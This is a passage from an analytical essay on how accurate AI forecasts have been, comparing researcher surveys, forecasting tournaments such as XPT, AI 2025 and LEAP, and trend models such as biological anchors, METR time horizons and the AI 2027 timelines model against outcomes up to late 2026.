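AI Impacts gets its later date by asking respondents first when AI could take over several particular occupations, including "AI researcher", and then when it could take over all occupations. The team assigns versions of its questions at random, so the gap in the table comes from the questions rather than from differences between the people answering them.

The order of the two dates is harder to defend than the size of the gap. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but researchers in all four surveys put full automation at least 56 years later.

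The 2023 medians are strange if taken literally. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether researchers really expect AI to outperform people at everything for generations without much changing, even though it would also be doing the AI research.

Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled view. Many had built a vision program or worked on robot arms and might never have thought about human-level AI in these terms, so they came up with an answer on the spot. He compares them to the respondents in a 2010 American poll, where more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". A list of real jobs may also make people think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. If so, the later date reflects more thought, though it still contradicts the earlier one.

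Most reports of these surveys quote only the all-tasks date. The reanalysis for AI Impacts combined the answers to both questions into one curve, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, while the all-tasks question alone gives a 50% chance by 2047. An analyst's choice of which answers to include therefore affects the forecast more than all the developments in AI between 2016 and 2024, which moved the all-tasks median by 19 years.

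Grace lists inconsistent answers first among the surveys' limitations. She adds that researchers disagree so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, although their average could still be good. She defends the surveys by arguing that governments have to act on guesses about AI anyway, and that many informed guesses are often better than one official's unstated guess. This is a reasonable argument for asking researchers, but it is not a reason to trust a particular year.

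### Milestones that have come due

Narrower questions provide the best check on that average. The 2016 survey asked about 32 specific abilities, from folding laundry to writing a history essay. In 2023 Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened and found six too early and six too late, which suggested no bias either way. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% range.

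Alexander's table also shows which abilities the researchers misjudged. Eleven milestones had a median date of 2023 or earlier, and AI had reached five of them, all within about a year of the forecast. These included the school essay (forecast for 2023) and poker at the level of a World Series winner (2019). The other six included laundry, telephone banking and three kinds of video game. The six milestones that AI reached sooner than expected had all been forecast for 2026, and most involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs.

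The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and its forecasts looked much worse. Writing in 2023, Alexander counted nine milestones that had arrived earlier than forecast and none that had arrived on time or late. But none of the 2022 median dates had passed by then, so no milestone could have counted as late.

Three of the nine milestones had already been met before the survey went out. An AI reached the poker milestone in 2019, but the researchers' median date for it was 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which researchers had placed four to ten years away. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Because one product met five of the milestones, those five misses are closer to one large surprise than to five separate errors.

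Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and seldom adjust it as time passes. In the six years between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved only three years later. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten. These round numbers support Alexander's suspicion, because people who had studied each problem separately would be unlikely to produce so many of them.

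On this account, the 2016 survey's good score was partly luck, because "about seven years" was right for essays in 2016 but badly wrong by 2022. The score could also still change, since nine more of the 2016 milestones had a median date of 2026, including assembling any Lego set, writing a US Top 40 song and beating the best human runners over five kilometres.

### A famous problem in mathematics

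Mathematics has produced the largest errors. In 2016 researchers' median date for AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066. By 2022 the median had moved to 2037, a far bigger change than for almost any other milestone. Even 2037 was too late, since AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

The survey of December 2024 also covered a harder milestone, solving a famous unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The milestone took less than two years to reach, compared with the roughly 30 that researchers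 had expected. Specialists on a forecasting panel expected it sooner but were also too cautious. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

The same correction may not apply to the 2042 date for human-level AI. Solving a famous problem takes only one success, but high-level machine intelligence requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever ability comes last. The experts in the 2016 survey gave dates that were too late for language, code and mathematics and too early for laundry. If physical work comes last, a survey can be decades too late on mathematics and still be about right, or even too early, on the date when machines can do everything.

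## Forecasting tournaments with scored questions

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI in 2042. Tournament questions cover events only a few months or years ahead, and organisers fix the questions and resolution criteria beforehand. This makes tournaments the best evidence on short-range AI forecasts. In the tournaments held since 2019, forecasters usually underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, and recently they have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They overestimated several other things, including public concern about AI.

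### A gold medal that forecasters thought unlikely

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, including four about AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary by the organisers, gives the probability each group assigned to the results.

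| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835, both close to 1, the worst possible score. AI Forecast Ledger counts the same gold medal as its only hit, so at least one public prediction was right about a result that both groups thought very unlikely.

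The two Brier scores look similar, although the experts gave the medal almost four times the superforecasters' probability, because squaring the gap between forecast and outcome barely distinguishes small probabilities. Betting odds would show the difference more clearly, since a 2.3% chance is about 1 in 43 and an 8.6% chance is about 1 in 12.

### Errors in both directions

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, despite the experts' advantage on AI. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

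The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster technical progress in general. The same expectation made their forecasts for climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. For the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real total was 0.01 million.

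Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that such rules had an advantage on many questions, because those questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

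An earlier tournament on Metaculus produced a similar mixture of errors. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, with prize money and 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no bias in the forecasts as a whole, because opposite errors balanced out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, but that could be chance.

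Prieto doubts that all of these measures track AI progress. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on research. The overestimates are therefore weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress in AI.

Metaculus did only slightly better than chance in this tournament. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which rises with the probability a forecaster gave to the true value. Someone who spread their probability evenly over every allowed answer would score zero. The Metaculus forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Forecasts on questions due in less than a year scored no better than forecasts on those due in about two years. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after,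 so the results are a poor guide to forecasting since then.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

The AI 2025 survey, which the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, collected forecasts for the end of 2025. In total, 421 people took part, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, partway through the survey. The bracketed figures in the table are the higher starting scores after that announcement.

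| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
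| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Of the five median forecasts of benchmark scores, two were almost exact, one was seven points too high, and two were too low. This record counts against any blanket claim that short-range AI forecasts fail. The OSWorld comparison is only approximate, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

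The clearest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on respondents' written explanations. Some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because doing so would attract scrutiny.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, partly by luck. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts before the o3 announcement and 275 afterwards. The earlier group's median was about 30 points too low, and the later group's was about 10 points too high. The combined median was 40%, closer to the actual result than either group's median.

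Respondents could also add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. For each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome. The average was 81%, close to perfect calibration. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

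The forecasts about danger were less accurate. Respondents predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The organisers ruled that all three had happened, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

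Those rulings also show that criteria fixed in advance can still become impossible to apply. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and stopped rating persuasion, so a fourth question could not be resolved. The organisers at first expected to leave the weapons question unresolved too, but later ruled it a yes. Without the weapons question, the average would have been a respectable 0.14.

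### An expert panel on mathematics, code and work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts since June 2025 and adds new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and polls superforecasters and the public as well. Most of LEAP's questions have distant resolution dates, but AI has already passed several of the forecast values.

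In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of at least 90%. AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than four years before the deadline.

The test had changed in the meantime. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. With a wrong answer key, a correct solution counts as a failure, so fixing such errors could raise scores without any progress in AI. This makes it uncertain how far off the experts were, though the score on the old version had already risen from 2% to 40% in about a year.

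The forecasts for computer programming proved too low even sooner. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025.

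The section had only 15 problems at the time, so each was worth almost seven percentage points, and a score of 33% means five solved problems. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could handle by the end of the year. The research organisation METR measures this by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase since 20 April was already more than four fifths of what the median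 expert expected by the end of the year.

Panelists also seem to have underestimated AI use at work, because the starting value they had seen was too low. They may even have overestimated how fast workers were adopting AI. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. Their starting value was 2% for late 2024, from an early version of an economics paper. The paper's revised range was 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, the panelists expected AI-assisted work to double, and it grew by only about 40% from the revised midpoint.

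### Revenue

Some of the largest errors have been in forecasts of revenue, which is harder to dismiss than a benchmark because it is money that customers pay. Forecasters usually work with annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

In the AI 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. The starting value was again part of the reason. The organisers gave $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Epoch AI found that many respondents simply expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

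Even very successful forecasters underestimated revenue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey but forecast only $17 billion. She wrote in a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. People usually expect the reverse, that AI will do well on tests and disappoint in practice.

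The underestimates continued in 2026. Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the AI 2027 scenario put the leading company at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd forecasts $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year, which may prove too high.

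OpenAI and Anthropic also underestimated their growth. The Information describes $85 billion in combined revenue by 2027 as an optimistic projection by the two companies. For 2026, Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2 times and Anthropic for four times or less. OpenAI's annualised revenue had almost doubled by August, close to its plan. Anthropic's had risen about sevenfold by the end of July, from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion, so its internal plan was too cautious, even though company leaders may exaggerate in public.

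OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their revenue in 2024, more than quadrupled it in 2025, and had multiplied it by another 3.5 by August 2026, to $105 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year. A cautious forecast based on that record was reasonable, but it would have been too low in all three years.

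The combined figure is approximate because Anthropic records everything the customer pays for sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI records only the share it receives. You and Bye also see signs that growth slowed during 2026, so extending the fastest stretch could produce a forecast that is too high.

### Few questions with shared causes

Few AI questions have been scored so far, and their outcomes aren't independent. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But if a single advance could produce all four, the chance could be as high as the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts.

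Better language models contributed to all four results, so the results are not independent and the larger chances are probably nearer the truth. The superforecasters still look badly wrong about AI, but bad luck could explain the experts' errors. The five AI 2025 benchmarks are not independent either, since models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. LEAP adds further missed forecasts on mathematics and code, but they come from the same period of fast progress.

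The choice of questions could also make forecasters look too cautious. A benchmark is most useful to researchers when AI can do some of it but not most of it, and scores often rise fastest in that range. Organisers who choose popular benchmarks may therefore select the abilities about to improve most. This limits what the results show about other abilities, but it doesn't excuse the errors, because participants knew which benchmark each question was about and could have allowed for how quickly scores on earlier ones had risen. The choice of benchmarks also can't explain the errors in the revenue forecasts.

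Cotra ran into this problem with ten predictions for the end of 2026. She chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of mastering and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In her August review, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she counted two of the easier tasks as done: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest olympiad problem. A third, making a simple text-based game, was probably within reach. Among the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed publishable mathematics but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

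Cotra had the impression that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and the August tally was still compatible with that. She acknowledges that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

The participants are another source of doubt. AI Digest recruited for the 2025 survey mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their good benchmark forecasts therefore can't represent those of the general public or of AI researchers as a whole. Their revenue forecast is more informative, because if people who expected such fast progress still guessed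 half the true figure, a more typical group would probably have guessed even less.

LEAP avoids some of this by selecting prominent experts, and its forecasts for benchmarks were too low. That fits the idea that the 2025 survey did well on benchmarks because it attracted people who expected fast progress. The 2026 survey closed on 25 January and covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its questions resolve at the end of December, which will give a second year of results from a similar audience.

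### Accuracy and views of long-term risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the 38 short-range questions with the risks they saw for humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as likely as inaccurate ones to expect a catastrophe, so the short-range results don't show which view of the distant future deserves extra weight.

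The AI 2025 survey had a similar result for timelines. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, a difference Epoch AI attributes to chance. One reason for the weak link between timelines and accuracy is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores matter for replacing human work.

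Forecasts about AGI itself are harder to score. In LEAP's spring 2026 round, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if that happened, a median year of 2050.

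The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives, so it is too early as an overall median. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives, a 50% overall chance requires a 62.5% chance among the futures in which it does. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it passes 62.5% around 2057. This puts the overall median about seven years later, though the figure is an approximation because it combines medians from different questions.

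Asking a panel to rule on AGI can also confuse readers about what the numbers mean. Respondents to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* predicted what share of the panel would choose each description of AI progress in 2030, but the paper presented the results, 23% for "rapid" progress and 28% for "slow", as the chances of each outcome. A predicted vote share is different from a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the slow scenario includes more progress on household robots than an optimistic Wall Street analyst expected.

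In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the long-term risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

The 2022 tournament also has a question due in 2030 on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83. If not, both groups will score below 0.01, so their scores on this question will barely differ.

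## Trend extrapolation and timeline models

Trend models forecast a distant date from measurements of past progress rather than from opinions about the date. A forecaster fits a trend to the measurements and calculates when it will reach a target level. For AGI, the target is harder to determine than the starting level or the rate of improvement, because nobody knows how much of any measured quantity AGI requires. Choosing the target therefore still involves a good deal of opinion.

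### A test on 53 technologies

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage a year, which is a general form of Moore's law. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330. Other technologies have no such trend, and coal still costs about what it did in 1890. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the cost histories of 53 technologies to test how far such trends can be trusted. For various dates in the past, they forecast later costs from earlier ones and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

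Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, *y*, changes by a fixed amount *μ* (the drift) plus a random shock *n*:

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*

In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. The usual alternative is a straight line with scatter around it, in which a bad year has no effect on later years.

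A forecaster using this model estimates the drift from past changes and extends it. The forecast can go wrong because of future shocks, or because the estimated drift is slightly off. If *K* is the typical size of a shock, *m* the number of past yearly changes and *τ* the number of years ahead, the variance of the error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term in the brackets comes from the *τ* future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which accumulates every year. With five past changes, the typical error is 1.1*K* one year ahead, 3.2*K* five years ahead and 5.5*K* ten years ahead. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, and in longer forecasts the error in the drift contributes more than the future shocks.

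The method worked well. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years coming in runs, the errors for different technologies and horizons followed one common distribution. Some trends broke, but not by enough or often enough to make forecasting useless. Farmer and Lafond didn't model the breaks separately, so the measured errors include them. From this record they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Experts did much worse in one case they mention, underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three for decades.

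This is good evidence for trend forecasting, as long as the forecast is a range. It is weaker evidence for AGI dates, because the test covers the cost of products that people could already buy, and forecasters didn't have to guess what cost would count as success.

A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. So if two trend models agree on a date, the second adds less support than it seems to.

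### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when someone would be able to afford it. For the first estimate, Cotra took a weighted average of five guesses, one of them based on the computing capacity of the human brain. For the second, she extended the trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers train an equally good AI with less computation. Her median estimate was that someone would be able to afford the training in the 2050s.

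Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with predicting that AI would improve mainly through more computation, but judges its date about twenty years too late. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices. She did not account for training runs getting longer, which added to the computation available. Her largest error was estimating algorithmic progress at 30% a year. Later estimates by Epoch AI, which John Crox used in a 2025 review of such models, put it at 200%.

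Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243. This input alone therefore made the model's efficiency estimate for 2025 too low by a factor of about 65.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her chief source was a paper which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at an ability that no system has yet. Her adjustment was reasonable, but it moved the estimate further from the truth. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image task.

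In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had shortened her own estimate to 2040 in 2022.

The same calculation with better inputs gives an earlier date, but this does not prove that AGI will arrive before the 2050s. The five guesses about how much computation AGI requires remain untested, and if it needs far more than Cotra assumed, her date could still turn out about right.

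### METR's task time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to relate to work. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete. The LEAP panel forecast the 80% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. METR also reports a 50% horizon.

Ordinary benchmarks are hard to extrapolate because AI soon scores close to 100% on them, and researchers then replace them with harder ones on a different scale. METR got around this by combining three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest were research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. METR measured all the tasks in human working time, so the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2025 could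 appear on the same graph.

The horizon has grown very fast. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 managed four-minute tasks in March 2023, o1 40-minute tasks in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 12-hour tasks in February 2026. These figures imply that the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

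To turn the trend into a date, suppose that AI can do one-hour tasks in March 2025 and the target is a work-month, or 167 hours. The length of the tasks AI can do must then double about 7.4 times, since 2^7.4 is about 167. At seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate for 2019–2025, that takes 52 months, until July 2029. At four months per doubling, it takes 30 months, until September 2027. A work-year target takes another 3.6 doublings, which add 25 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one.

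Even the starting level, what AI can do today, is uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is three and a half doublings above the bottom, or 14 months of progress at four months per doubling.

The range is so wide partly because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new set also gave a faster recent trend, about tenfold growth a year compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate, according to *METR Time Horizons*. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a sizeable part of their computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

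The forecast date depends more on whether the faster trend is real than on any other question about the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI ability and tested which better predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

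A longer horizon isn't the same as AGI. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software work with a clear test of success, and the trend could look very different in another field. Second Thoughts argues that METR's original study contained little about AGI and that people misread it as a forecast of AGI within five years.

### The AI 2027 model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built the best-known model based on METR's trend to support the AI 2027 scenario. Their milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

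The simpler of their two methods extends the time horizon. Its main inputs are below, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Starting 80% time horizon, March 2025 | 15 minutes |
| Horizon required | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years); Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 work-years) |
| Doubling time at the start | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get faster, even without AI's help | Lifland: 45%; Jurkovic: 40% |
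| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |

The ranges for the target task length are wide. Lifland's 80% range runs from one month to 1,200 years because METR's neat tasks are easier than real work, and nobody knew how much longer a neat task must be to make up for the difference.

The shape of the curve has an even stronger effect. Ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months and end in spring 2031. In the faster-than-exponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the same 16.3 doublings take only 37 months, ending in spring 2028. (Both dates leave out the model's other steps, such as AI speeding up its own development.)

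In that version, infinitely many doublings would take 45 months, so AI would pass any target by December 2028. The enormous uncertainty about the target therefore made little difference in nearly half of Lifland's simulations.

The authors expected faster doublings for two reasons. First, METR's data showed a doubling time of 3.5 months since 2024, half the long-run figure, though this estimate rested on few data points. Second, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects, since someone who can plan a month's work already has most of the skills needed to plan two months' work.

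The blogger titotal published a long critique of the model in 2025. He objected that very little data supported the model, that none supported its faster-than-exponential curve, and that the curve's particular form was arbitrary. With so many free choices, a modeller can fit the same history with curves that give very different dates. He also pointed out that the model's developers had replaced the output of one fitted curve with their own judgement, and that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical run of the model.

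Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They apologised for the graph and agreed that the curve's form was fairly arbitrary. They defended using judgement where data were missing, because a model restricted to measured quantities would leave out things that clearly matter. They said that without any built-in acceleration, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the chance would still be above 10%. They considered the model the least bad one available and invited others to do better.

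Their defence is fair, but it means the model's date is mostly a careful statement of what a few well-informed people believed, and METR's data limit those beliefs only loosely. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

The models' results also changed considerably within weeks. The time-horizon method first gave Lifland a median of 2027, then 2029 after he revised it in May 2025. The median from the second method, which starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds time for each remaining gap, went from 2028 to 2030. His final estimate, which allowed for influences outside the models, had been 2030 from the start. A bug reported in December 2025 had made the model overstate how much AI would speed up its own development along the way, moving the median by about nine months.

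### Revisions in both directions

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, with later dates than the scenario's. The new milestone was the "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians changed over the following year.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
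|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the spring revision. METR's enlarged task set and three new models pointed to faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group had also become more confident about the target, but based on much less systematic evidence.

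By August the group had a method that did not use the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and put the level for an automated coder at 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so his forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

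This approach makes the target less uncertain but the starting level more uncertain. A METR study had found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave a figure of 4. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is between the two and is based partly on a colleague's private estimate.

A third method extrapolated revenue, and all three gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The comparison of Moore's and Wright's laws suggests caution, because when methods follow the same boom, if one is wrong, the others probably are too.

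The group has also graded the scenario by comparing its pace with that of real events. It estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace in spring 2026 and at 70–90% in August. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 70–90%, it would arrive between summer 2027 and January 2028. The group is grading its own work, and a single percentage leaves out differences between parts of the scenario. Revenue, for example, ran ahead of it.

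### METR's report on Anthropic

The November revision was a response to one report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR's staff saw internal test scores, training data and results for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

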